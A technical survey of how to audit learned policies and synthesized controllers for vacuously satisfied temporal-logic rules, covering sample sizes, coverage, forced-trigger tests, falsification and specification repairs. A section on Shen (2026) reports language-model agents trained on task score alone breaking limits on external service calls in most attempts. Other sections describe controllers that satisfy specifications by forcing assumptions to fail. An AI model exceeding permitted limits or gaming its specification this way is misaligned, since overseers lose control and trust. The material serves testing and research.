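If a policy complies with probability $c$ in each triggered episode, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent triggered episodes is $c^n$. For $c = 0.99$, this probability first drops below 5% at $n = 299$. A reviewer who sees no failures in 299 such episodes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the policy complies in at least 99% of triggered episodes.

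If the trigger occurs in 1% of episodes, collecting 299 triggered ones takes about 29,900 episodes. If the reviewer decides beforehand to tolerate one failure, the test needs 473 triggered episodes, or about 47,300 in all. Showing compliance of at least 99.9% takes 2,995 triggered episodes without a failure, or almost 300,000 in all.

The number of triggers in a fixed batch varies by chance, so about half of all batches of 29,900 episodes would contain fewer than 299. It is better to keep running until the 299th trigger. This doesn't bias the result, because when to stop depends on how often the trigger occurred and not on whether the policy complied.

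Even a large batch of simulations may rarely trigger the requirement being tested. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, one requirement forbids a simulated car to shift from second gear to first and back to second within 2.5 seconds. The shift from second to first, which triggers the rule, occurred in only 11 of 2,000 runs. Even if the car complied in all 11 and those runs were a random sample, they would support only the claim that it complies at least 76% of the time. They weren't a random sample, because an optimiser chose the inputs while looking for violations.

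When a rule has a time limit, an event counts as a trigger only if it happens while it can still affect the verdict. The paper calls this period the condition's effective interval and gives a procedure for calculating it. For example, the transmission simulation lasts 30 seconds, but the gear rule applies only to shifts in the first 27.5, which leaves time to see what happens next, so a shift at 29 seconds is not a trigger. When one trigger sits inside another ("if *b*, then whenever *c*, *d* must follow"), each has its own interval and needs its own count.

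Counting triggers can also expose a mistake in the formula. In English, another transmission requirement is that the car must exceed a speed of 80 within 10 seconds *and* keep its engine speed below 4,500 from then on. The published formula has an implication instead of "and", so a car satisfies it by being slower than 80 at any one moment in the first 10 seconds. In 1,996 of the 2,000 runs, the car never reached 80 in that time, so those runs satisfy the formula but fail the requirement as worded.

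### Measures from process mining

Process mining is the study of event logs from organisations, such as records of hospital treatments or traffic fines. The logs consist of finite traces, and researchers often write rules about them in LTLf, so they encountered vacuous satisfaction long before anyone applied the idea to learned policies. In *On the relevance of a business constraint to an event log*, Di Ciccio, Maggi and colleagues (2018) give an example with 1,001 traces. In 1,000, a patient eats and then measures glucose, and in the other, a patient drinks water and then measures glucose. "Measure glucose after eating" and "measure glucose after drinking water" both hold in every trace, although only one trace tests the rule about water.

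One remedy is to make vacuous satisfaction a separate verdict. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) classifies each trace as satisfying a rule, violating it or satisfying it vacuously. These three counts are enough to calculate both the trigger rate and compliance.

A trigger may occur more than once in a trace, so counting traces and counting triggers can give different results. *Measuring the Interestingness of Temporal Logic Behavioral Specifications in Process Mining* (Cecconi, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022) applies the rule "if *a* happens, *b* happens later" to three traces, *abcd*, *abca* and *ac*. Only the first trace satisfies the rule, so counting traces gives 1/3. Across the three traces, *a* occurs four times and *b* follows it twice, so counting triggers gives 1/2. Researchers have called both measures "support".

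The term "confidence" is also used inconsistently. In *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025), it is the number of traces that satisfy the rule divided by the number that trigger it, so it measures compliance once the rule is triggered. *Comprehensive Process Drift Detection with Visual Analytics* (2019) calls compliance per trigger "support" and defines confidence as support multiplied by the share of traces that contain a trigger. In its example log of seven traces, 8 of 10 triggers lead to compliance and six traces contain a trigger, so support is 0.8 and confidence is 0.8 × 6/7, or about 0.69. A report on a policy should therefore state the numerator and denominator.

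The definitions also have to cover rules that were never triggered. *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* avoids dividing by zero by setting the denominator to at least 1, which gives such a rule a confidence of 0. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) describes two ratios, the share of triggers that lead to compliance and the share that lead to a violation, and both are 0 if there are no triggers. The accurate entry for an untriggered rule is "undefined", because either ratio is misleading when read alone: 0 compliance suggests that the rule always failed, and 0 violation that it never did.

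A clause's trigger depends on how the formula is written. The clause G(*act* → F *reset*) is logically equivalent to G(¬F *reset* → ¬*act*), whose trigger is that no visit to *reset* is still to come. That condition holds at the end of every episode that finishes on the goal square. The path that avoids *act* therefore has a trigger rate of 0 under the first wording and 1 under the second. Di Ciccio and colleagues avoid this problem by working from the rule's automaton, which is the same for both wordings. They found that their test of whether a rule was relevant to a trace agreed with the intuition behind earlier definitions, but their counts of activations agreed only partly. They conclude that nobody can count activations satisfactorily for every formula unless its author supplies more information. For an audit, the simplest solution is to write down each clause's trigger before looking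 at any episodes.

Process miners also worry about rules that hold by coincidence, so Cecconi and colleagues adapt more than two dozen measures to temporal rules. One of them, lift, is the probability of the response after the trigger divided by the response's overall probability. Suppose two office robots must go to the front desk after an alarm, which each hears in 20% of episodes, and both always do. The first goes to the desk only after an alarm, so its lift is 1/0.2, or 5. The second has a delivery route that ends at the desk in every episode, so its lift is 1, which means the alarm doesn't make a visit any more likely.

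| | Goes to the desk only after an alarm | Always ends at the desk |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Compliance once triggered | 1 | 1 |
| Share of episodes with a desk visit | 0.2 | 1 |
| Lift | 5 | 1 |

Both robots obey the rule, and *desk* has a conditional vacuity of 0.8 for both. A lift of 1 shows that the second robot's visits don't depend on the alarm, so it might ignore alarms altogether if its route changed. A lift of 1 is therefore a reason to test the robot on another route. A high lift doesn't prove that a robot responds to the alarm, because something else could cause both the alarm and the visits. These figures count whole episodes, whereas Cecconi and colleagues evaluate a rule at each event.

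### Three meanings of coverage

Testers often summarise a set of runs with a coverage percentage. This can be formula coverage (the share of the specification that the runs exercised), system coverage (the share of the system that the specification constrains) or state coverage (the share of states that the runs visited). All three can be high even when a clause is untested.

Kupferman (2006), in *Sanity checks in formal verification*, treats vacuity and system coverage as two versions of the same experiment. The vacuity test changes part of the formula, while the coverage test changes a state of the system and checks whether the system still satisfies the original formula. If it does, the specification doesn't cover that state.

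The following table applies these ideas to the two eight-move paths across the 25-square frozen lake. The values are calculated from the definitions.

| Measure | Path around *act* | Path through *act* |
|---|---|---|
| Labels exercised | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Monitor transitions that create or discharge the *reset* obligation | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Visited squares that the specification covers | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
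| Squares visited | 9 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

The path around *act* exercises 75% of the labels without having to visit *reset*. Adding three more prohibitions to the specification would raise this to 6 of 7, or 86%, because a bare prohibition counts as exercised in every successful episode. The prohibition on holes also makes system coverage complete on both paths, because relabelling any visited square as a hole would violate G ¬*hole*. The reset clause adds nothing to this coverage.

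When a trigger depends on timing, a test can also cover every state without ever setting it off. The office robot could visit every room over many episodes and never be in the corridor at step 3, when the siren may sound. Ball and Kupferman give an example from software, where the counterpart of visiting every state is running every branch of a program. Their program should replace each "01" in a string with "21". The test string 01101000 runs every branch of the program and produces the right answer. But the specification, a small program that checks the output, has a separate branch for strings that begin with 001, and this test never runs that branch. On the input 001, the program returns 001 instead of 021.

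The monitor's transitions are the most informative of these measures for a triggered clause, and recording them adds almost no overhead. Ball and Kupferman point out that if the monitor is deterministic, a program can mark each transition as the monitor takes it. Transition coverage is the only row in the table with a value of zero for the path around *act*. But a single episode through *act* raises it to 2 of 2, so complete transition coverage can't replace 299 triggered episodes.

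### Starting the agent where the rule applies

A reviewer who can make the trigger occur in every episode needs 299 episodes instead of 29,900. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* suggests doing this for the transmission by using the few triggered runs to choose starting conditions that always satisfy the trigger.

On the frozen lake, the obvious test is to start the agent on the activation square. If the policy takes the monitor's state as an input, it must receive the state in which *reset* is outstanding, or it will act as if no reset were required. An agent that starts on *act* with all eight moves left has more time than one that arrives there after two moves, so the test may be easier than the real situation. If too few moves are left, no agent could comply, and a failure would not be evidence of a flaw in the policy.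 A program can check this beforehand by calculating the highest probability with which any policy could comply from the chosen start.

Another way is to have a simple script steer the agent from the usual start to *act* and then hand control to the policy. The clock, the monitor and any memory the policy has then hold values that could occur in an ordinary episode.

If the environment controls the trigger, the reviewer can inject the event. For the office robot, that means sounding the siren in every episode and locking the side room, because a robot waiting there would not hear it. The event has to reach the robot's sensors. If the test program only sets the label *alarm* to true in the monitor, the monitor will record a violation when the robot doesn't go to the desk, even though the robot received no signal to go there.

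The start or the event also has to vary between runs. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, 299 repetitions from the same square provide no more evidence than one. In that case, the reviewer should list the situations in which the trigger can occur and run each once.

### Searching for a violation after the trigger

In a large simulator, nobody may know in advance which situations set off the trigger or make compliance hard. Engineers search for these situations with falsification, which *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues, 2020) describes as an optimisation problem. A program picks inputs, runs the simulation and scores how far the run was from violating the specification. An optimiser then picks new inputs that should lower the score, and this repeats until the score falls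 below zero or time runs out.

Rules with a trigger can leave the optimiser without guidance. For the warehouse vehicle that must visit an inspection station after exceeding 10 km/h, the score is the larger of $10 - v$ and $2 - d$, where $v$ is its top speed and $d$ its closest later distance from the station. A vehicle that always drives right up to the station scores 6 at 4 km/h, 2 at 8 km/h and 2 at 12 km/h. An optimiser that varies only the speed therefore gets the same score at 8 km/h, where the rule isn't triggered, as at 12 km/h, where it is. If the labels are simply true or false, as on the frozen lake, the score doesn't measure distance at all.

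*Vacuity aware falsification for MTL request-response specifications* (Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by splitting the search in two. The program first looks for inputs that satisfy the trigger, then for a violation of the whole rule. For the vehicle, the first search would use only $10 - v$, which keeps falling until the vehicle exceeds the limit.

The same group tested the method on a Toyota Technical Center model of an engine's air-fuel controller (Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2017, in *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report*). A sharp rise or fall in the throttle angle triggers the rule, which requires the error in the air-fuel ratio to stay within a narrow bound from one to five seconds after the change. The group tightened the bound so that violations could be found. Each search could run up to 100 simulations, and the table shows how many of 50 searches found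 a violation.

| How the search chose inputs | Ordinary falsification | Vacuity-aware falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 7 | 9 |
| Simulated annealing | 9 | 29 |

Simulated annealing is a search that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. With it, the vacuity-aware method succeeded about three times as often, and the 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals for the two success rates (9–31% and 43–72%) don't overlap. The gain with random inputs is small enough that it could be due to chance.

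In a further experiment, the group allowed only inputs that always set off the trigger, and simulated annealing found a violation in just 4 of 50 searches. They conclude that the difficulty lies in violating the requirement, not in triggering it. That doesn't explain why looking for the trigger first helped so much. The mismatch may be partly because each of these inputs was a single pulse, in which the throttle opens past 40 degrees and closes again within five seconds. This guarantees the trigger but excludes most of the other ways a driver might cause it. The group also found that the search produced many more violations when it forced the trigger into the first half of the simulation. They couldn't attribute this to having more time afterwards, because the requirement covers only the five seconds after the trigger.

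A policy could behave the same way. If every test starts the agent on *act* from the same direction with the same time left, the trigger rate is 100%, but the tests may miss the one approach from which the agent skips *reset*.

In 29 of 50 searches, the program found at least one bad input among up to 100. It had selected those inputs for being close to a violation, so these success rates don't measure compliance, and a failed search isn't evidence of 99% compliance. Falsification is useful for finding a violation, but estimating how often violations occur requires randomly chosen triggered episodes.

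### Changing the permission and keeping the task

A reviewer can also keep the agent's situation fixed and change whether the rule applies to it. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) did this with language-model agents. Its rules are written instructions rather than temporal-logic formulas, and programs check the agent's actions against them without vacuity scores, but the design carries over to temporal-logic specifications.

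Shen gave agents a task that they complete by local computation and calls to an external service, with instructions that limit the number of calls. The task had a restricted and an expanded limit, but the work, tools and score were the same, so a run with many calls could break the rule in one version and be acceptable in the other. Comparing an agent's behavior in the two versions shows whether it responds to the limit. An agent that makes few calls in both would comply perfectly with the restricted limit, but this may be only because it never makes many calls.

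Agents trained only on the task score did more real work under both limits, but under the restricted one they also broke the rule far more often than before training. For these tasks, Shen selected cases in which some violation scores higher than any permitted run. In one experiment, only a quarter of the training tasks had such a violation, yet by the end the agent committed one in 97.9% of attempts on a task with external calls.

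Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty from the score for any violation. Agents trained this way on resource limits also did better on 32 new tasks whose requirements changed partway through, completing 89.1% without a violation, compared with 53.1% for agents trained on the score alone. As with a satisfaction probability of 0.99, the measure of success did not reflect this difference, because both groups did all the required work. Shen also reports that the trained agents adapted when their permissions expanded, so they had not merely learned to avoid external calls.

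Before using a task, Shen confirmed that compliance was possible by running a permitted solution through the same tools the agent would have. Tests that force a trigger need the same check.

The method is easy to apply to the frozen lake if the agent can observe whether the reset rule is in force. The test would run the agent on the same map with the rule on and off, and compare how often it crosses *act* and how often it then visits *reset*. A policy trained with the rule always on doesn't receive this input, so the comparison would require training a new policy.

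### When the forced start is unfamiliar to the policy

A policy that learned to avoid a trigger may have had little practice responding to it. In tabular Q-learning, the estimates for a state never visited in training keep their starting values. If those are all zero, the agent's first move from that state depends on how the program breaks ties. In an unfamiliar state, a neural network extrapolates from training states that may have little in common with the new one.

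A failure from a forced start shows that the policy breaks the rule in that state, but not why. The policy may have learned to break the rule from the training reward, or it may have learned nothing about the situation. Training logs can help to distinguish these explanations. If the agent crossed *act* only twice in training, lack of practice is the more likely cause, but if it crossed *act* thousands of times and still skips *reset*, more practice of the same kind probably won't help.

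A pass is also ambiguous. If *reset* lies on the shortest route from the chosen start to the goal, an agent that has not learned the rule will still comply. The test is better if the shortest route from the start does not go through *reset*.

Setting the monitor, the clock and the agent's position separately can produce a forced start that no sequence of moves leads to, such as one with a visit to *reset* already required at step 0 and the agent on a square far from *act*. A failure from such a start is no reason to reject the policy. Steering the agent to the trigger with legal moves rules out these starts, although it can still lead to states the policy never saw in training.

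Measured compliance in forced tests also depends on how the reviewer chose the starts. Suppose 90% of real alarms sound when the robot is near the desk and 10% when it is far away. If the robot always complies from nearby but only half the time from far away, its real compliance is 95%. A test that uses near and far starts equally often would give 75%, and one with only near starts would give 100%. Reporting compliance separately for each kind of start avoids this problem, and a reader who knows how often each occurs in practice can combine the figures.

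## Repairing and reporting a clause that was never exercised

A designer may object that a policy that avoids a trigger needs no repair. A firefighting robot that has never encountered a fire may be doing what its owner hoped, and the owner would not want it to start fires to show that it can put them out.

The rule G(*fire* → F *extinguished*) permits a robot to light a fire as long as it puts the fire out later. If the designer wants no fires, the specification is at fault and should include the prohibition G ¬*fire*. On the frozen lake the equivalent clause is G ¬*act*, and all 50 agents in Bacchiani's control experiment learned an objective that forbids *act*. Once the specification contains that prohibition, every satisfying policy leaves *reset* idle, so the environmental floor rises to 1 and the policy that avoids *act* no longer has excess vacuity.

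Adding the prohibition G ¬*fire* doesn't help when a fire starts by accident, and it can remove the agent's reason to respond. If the agent receives a sparse acceptance reward for G ¬*fire* ∧ G(*fire* → F *extinguished*), any fire makes the first clause fail permanently, so the agent gets no reward whether or not it fetches the extinguisher. The response needs a separate reward and a separate test in episodes that begin with a fire the agent didn't start.

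### Four repairs and their side effects

If the designer wants the agent to meet the trigger, they can repair the formula by adding "F trigger". On the lake this gives φ ∧ F *act*, which rules out the path around *act*. Agents could probably learn to satisfy this formula, since those in the control experiment's other group learned to visit *act*. But the agent would cross *act* in every deployed episode, even when nobody needs it to, and a taxi with the same repair would raise its maintenance flag on every trip.

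The repair does more damage when the environment controls the trigger. In the office building, the siren sounds in 20% of episodes, so no robot could satisfy a specification containing F *alarm* more often than that. In the other 80%, a sparse acceptance reward would be zero whether or not the robot delivered the parcel.

Changing the reward can bring the same problem back. Suppose the designer rewards only episodes that exercise *reset*. These are the episodes that satisfy φ but fail F *goal* ∧ G ¬*hole* ∧ G ¬*act*, or equivalently, those that satisfy φ ∧ F *act*.

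A bonus on top of the ordinary reward is gentler, but the agent may accept more failures to earn it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of just over 4% for exercising the clause is enough to make a 12-step route better than an 8-step one. With a 20% bonus, the agent would prefer the longer route even if it failed 13% of the time. If the designer gives the bonus at every visit, the agent may alternate between *act* and *reset* to collect it repeatedly.

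Switching to another of the three rewards in Bacchiani's experiment is safer but doesn't reliably prevent vacuous policies. By the reconstructed counts, acceptance-distance shaping still produced a vacuous policy in 24 of 50 runs.

Randomising starts or events in training gives the agent practice with the clause without changing the specification. Some episodes could begin on *act* with *reset* outstanding, or the simulator could sound the siren at random times. From the usual start the agent may still go around *act*, so its conditional vacuity can stay at 1. The repair can still have worked, because it is meant to improve compliance after a trigger, which only forced tests can measure.

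But if the siren sounds in every training episode, a robot that always ends its route at the front desk earns the full reward without listening for the siren. Adding episodes without a siren and a penalty for needless trips would reward the robot for distinguishing the two cases. Random starts can also place the agent in situations that never arise in practice, and a neural network that learns to handle those may get worse at the ordinary ones. Bacchiani doesn't test this repair.

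Choosing between finished policies needs no retraining. If two policies have the same satisfaction probability and task return, Bacchiani recommends the one that exercises the clause, because the other's behavior when the clause matters has not been observed. But in the lake environment, the evidence for the preferred policy is a single path. That policy would break the rule every time if *reset* became unreachable, while the rejected one would still comply.

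Preferring the less vacuous policy is even worse advice when the trigger is a hazard. In SGW9, the agent must avoid touching a bomb after a dangerous streak, so the less vacuous policy gets into more dangerous streaks. A reviewer would do better to keep the cautious policy and force a dangerous streak in simulation.

### Controllers that ignore the trigger

Reactive synthesis is a way of building a controller without training. A program takes a temporal-logic formula and constructs a controller that satisfies it whatever inputs arrive. The standard example is an arbiter that lets two processes take turns with a shared resource. Process 1 requests access with $r_1$ and the arbiter grants it with $g_1$, and likewise for process 2:

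$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg(g_1 \land g_2) \;\land\; \mathsf{G}(r_1 \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,g_1) \;\land\; \mathsf{G}(r_2 \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,g_2).$$

Balachander, Filiot and Raskin (2023), in *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints*, report that three synthesis tools all return the same controller for this formula, one that alternates between the two grants and ignores the requests. Replacing $r_1$ with true turns the second clause into GF $g_1$, which the alternating controller also satisfies, so the request has no effect. Unlike on the lake, the trigger may occur often here, but the controller would produce the response anyway, like the office robot whose route always ends at the desk.

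*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) suggests replacing "implies" with "if and only if", which gives G($r_1$ ↔ F $g_1$), to make a controller that responds to requests more likely. Taken literally, this formula is too strong, because no controller can satisfy it when a request follows a step without one. If process 1 makes no request at step 2 but makes one at step 3, the request requires a grant at step 3 or later, while the absence of a request at step 2 forbids any grant from step 2 on.

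On the frozen lake, the same change would make matters worse. G(*act* ↔ F *reset*) rejects the path through *act*, because at the start the agent isn't on *act* but will visit *reset* later. The path around *act* still passes if it also avoids *reset*.

Non-vacuous synthesis keeps the formula and asks more of the controller. Every run (A) must satisfy φ, and for each label ψ at least one run (E) must exercise it:

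$$\mathsf{A}\,\varphi \;\land\; \bigwedge_{\psi} \mathsf{E}\,\neg\,\text{strengthen}(\varphi,\psi).$$

For $r_1$, the second part requires a run in which grants to process 1 eventually stop. The alternating controller has no such run. To find a controller that has one, a program fixes the number of states and uses a constraint solver to search for transitions and outputs that satisfy both parts. If the solver finds none, the program allows more states.

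Requiring only one run that exercises the label is a weak condition, so the method can continue from the first controller it finds and search for a less vacuous one. A second controller is less vacuous if it has a run exercising the label for every input sequence where the first controller had one, and for at least one more. The program can repeat this step to look for controllers that respond to requests in more and more situations.

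For some specifications this search never ends. Suppose the controller must eventually grant any request that stays on forever. A grant is needless if the request later drops. A controller that waits 10 steps before granting avoids some needless grants, one that waits 11 steps avoids more, and so on. There is no least vacuous controller, because one that waited forever would break the rule. Continuing the search produces controllers that are ever larger and slower to respond, which few users would want. Other specifications have several best controllers, each avoiding something the others can't. For example, if at least one of two grants must come at the second step, one controller can withhold the first grant and another the second, but none can withhold both.

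To test whether less vacuous controllers are closer to what a designer intends, the method's developers took complete specifications for three two-client arbiters, deleted some clauses and ran non-vacuous synthesis on the rest. In all three cases, the program found a controller that also satisfied the deleted clauses, after at most four rounds. They caution that nothing guarantees this. In at least one case, the test favoured the method because the deleted clauses forbade unnecessary grants, which the method discourages anyway. The extra computation was usually manageable. On 164 benchmark specifications with a 60-minute limit, non-vacuous synthesis timed out on three that ordinary synthesis solved.

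Non-vacuous synthesis suits an arbiter because the processes make the requests, so the method can require a sensible response to a request without giving the arbiter a reason to cause requests. On the lake, the agent controls the trigger. A deterministic policy there has only one run, so requiring a run that exercises *reset* would make the agent pass through *act* every time, just as F *act* would.

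Balachander and colleagues instead have the user supply short examples of what the controller should do. For the arbiter, two examples with five steps in total are enough. The first starts with no requests and no grants, which already rules out the alternating controller, and then each process requests access in turn and receives it at once. In the second, both processes request access together, and the arbiter serves process 1 and then process 2. The program generalises from these examples while ensuring that the formula holds for all inputs. It produces the small controller that Balachander and colleagues say they would have written by hand. Adding three more formulas to the specification, by comparison, gave a controller with nine states.

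Examples can describe a response without requiring the agent to cause the trigger. For instance, a user could show a robot putting out a fire that has already started. But the user has to think of the right cases, whereas non-vacuous synthesis derives its requirements from the formula. Balachander and colleagues suggest combining the two by generating examples automatically and asking the user which ones are desirable. If the user rejected an example in which the agent crosses *act*, the designer would know that the specification needs a prohibition. Both methods construct controllers from formulas without a task reward, so their results don't show how well the idea would work for a learned policy.

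### Meeting a guarantee by breaking its assumption

Many specifications have the form "assumption → guarantee", where the assumption describes how the environment should behave. The assumption is the trigger, so a controller can satisfy the specification by making the assumption false. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare such a controller to a coach who promises to win a match as long as no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring a player.

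Their formal example is

$$\big(\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,r \;\land\; \mathsf{G}(r \rightarrow \mathsf{X}(\neg r \;\mathsf{W}\; g))\big) \;\rightarrow\; \mathsf{G}(r \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,g),$$

where W is like "until" but also allows the second condition never to occur. The environment must make infinitely many requests and must not repeat a request before receiving a grant. In return, the system must grant every request at the next step. A system that never grants anything leaves the environment with no way to keep its side. After the first request, the environment must either repeat it too early or stop making requests, and both break the assumption.

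A reviewer can detect this with the replacement test by replacing the whole guarantee with false. The new formula holds exactly when the assumption fails, and every run of the system that grants nothing satisfies the formula.

GR(1), a popular form of synthesis, interprets the implication more strictly. The system may not break a guarantee about individual steps before the environment has broken an assumption about individual steps. According to Bloem and colleagues, this rules out the behaviour above, but only because the guarantee has a deadline. If the guarantee becomes G(*r* → F *g*), the system can again grant nothing, because no single step can break a guarantee of an eventual grant.

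Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, encountered the problem on a real robot. Their synthesized controller stopped the forklift where it could force the environment to violate an assumption. Their main goal also shows how an exception can leave a requirement unexercised. The forklift must repeatedly either drop cargo, have its emergency switch pressed or detect a low obstacle. Unless another clause forbids it, the forklift can meet this goal by parking in front of a low obstacle, without ever delivering anything.

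*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a similar problem with two robots. The specification assumes that the second robot keeps allowing doors to open, but the first robot can move to a cell where it blocks the second. The suggested repair also counts the assumption as met whenever the second robot is in the top row, so blocking it there no longer helps the controller.

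A check before synthesis can find such assumptions. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, 2008) require that the environment be able to meet the assumption whatever the system does. The request example fails this check because a system that grants nothing can always break the assumption. Bloem and colleagues describe the same condition as sufficient but rather strong, so the check will also reject some harmless specifications.

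An assumption can pass the check and still leave a clause unexercised. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, a system must eventually grant every request but may not grant anything immediately after a *cancel* signal. The environment could cancel forever, so no system can guarantee a grant. Assuming G ¬*cancel*, meaning that *cancel* is never sent, solves that problem, but the resulting system would ignore *cancel*. A weaker assumption is that after each request *cancel* is eventually absent, unless a grant has already come. This leaves the system with a reason to respond to the signal. A simulator that never sends *cancel* during training would have much the same effect on a learned policy as the stronger assumption.

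A reviewer can count how often the assumption fails under the trained policy and under a harmless reference policy in the same environment. If it fails more often under the trained policy, that policy may be causing the failures.

### Automatic refinement can remove the trigger

When an agent fails to learn a specification, a program can rewrite the specification to make it easier. AutoSpec, which Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) present in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, breaks a task into legs between regions and looks for legs on which the agent often fails. It then tries four changes:

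- shrinking the target region or the safe region
- adding a waypoint
- keeping only the starting states from which the agent tends to succeed
- routing the agent through another region.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original. This guarantee doesn't prevent vacuity. The strengthened formula F *goal* ∧ G ¬*hole* ∧ G ¬*act* implies the original FrozenLake specification, so it is a sound refinement by this standard, even though it makes *reset* irrelevant.

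AutoSpec's language has no operator for "whenever", but a designer could write the reset rule as a choice between two routes. The agent either reaches the goal without touching *act*, or visits *reset* and then reaches the goal without touching *act* afterwards. This is equivalent to the original rule as long as episodes end at the goal. If agents heading for *reset* often fall into a hole next to *act*, AutoSpec may mark the area around their last few positions as unsafe. If that area includes *act*, the agent can't touch *act* on either route, so no satisfying policy can exercise the original rule.

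This case is hypothetical, but the published experiments include the same kind of change. In one, AutoSpec marked the area around a narrow passage as unsafe, so the agent took a longer, safer route, which raised its success rate from 30% to 75%. That is a good result for navigation, where nobody needs the agent to use the passage. In another, dropping unpromising starting states raised the success rate from 40% to 80%, so a reviewer should check whether the new figure includes runs from the dropped states.

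Ambadkar and colleagues measure success by satisfaction probability, which rose from about 20% to 60% on randomised maps with 100 rooms. This probability doesn't show whether a clause was lost in refinement. To check, a reviewer could compare the original clause's environmental floor among policies that satisfy the original specification with its floor among those that satisfy the refined one. If the floor rises from 0 to 1, the refinement has made the clause idle.

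### Choosing an action and writing the report

The right repair depends on why the clause was never exercised, or why the audit was inconclusive. Bacchiani recommends a different action for each of six outcomes.

| Audit outcome | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Equally good policies differ in vacuity, and the training reward predicts the difference | Prefer the policy that exercises the clause, or retrain towards it, and add tests that force the trigger |
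| The clause plays the same role under every training reward | Document the role as a property of the environment and don't credit the training method |
| Vacuity varies between policies, but the reward doesn't predict it | Report the variation without attributing it to the reward, and gather more data only if the cause matters |
| The task reward and the specification favour different policies | Reconsider the task reward, the formula or the acceptance threshold before comparing vacuity |
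| A satisfying policy exists, but some rewards don't reliably produce one | Change the reward, curriculum, exploration or training budget before calling the specification infeasible |
| Weakening the clause doesn't give a valid retraining experiment | Draw no causal conclusion and design a better experiment, for example with two objectives that can't share an optimal policy |

The list doesn't cover cases where the designer wanted the policy to avoid the trigger, so a reviewer should ask whether this is one before following the advice in the first row. The second row also needs care, because all the learners can avoid a trigger even when it is reachable in the environment.

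A report can then include a short form for each clause. The form below describes a FrozenLake policy that always avoids *act*. The form's count of task-reward policies that avoid *act* is the one reconstructed earlier from published averages.

| Entry | Reset clause, policy that goes around *act* |
|---|---|
| Clause and trigger | G(*act* → F *reset*); the agent enters *act* |
| Did the designer want avoidance? | Unknown |
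| Satisfaction probability | 1 |
| Trigger rate | 0 |
| Compliance after a trigger | Undefined |
| Conditional vacuity of *reset* | 1 |
| Environmental floor | 0, so the policy's excess is 1 |
| Task-only baseline | 49 of 50 policies satisfy the specification; about 28 of them avoid *act* |
| Forced tests | None |
| Conclusion | The policy reaches the goal safely by avoiding *act*, although the map allows it to comply by visiting *reset*. Its behaviour after entering *act* is unknown. |

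One forced test may be enough to fill the gap in this form. If the start and goal are opposite corners of a 5-by-5 grid and the limit is eight moves, an agent has time to comply only if it reached *act* by a shortest route. The policy and the map are deterministic, so a single run from *act*, with the clock and monitor set as if the agent had just arrived by such a route, covers every case in which compliance is possible. If the agent visits *reset* and then the goal, the reviewer can record that it complies. If it doesn't, the designer can retrain it with some episodes starting on *act*, or decide that the rule should have been a prohibition.
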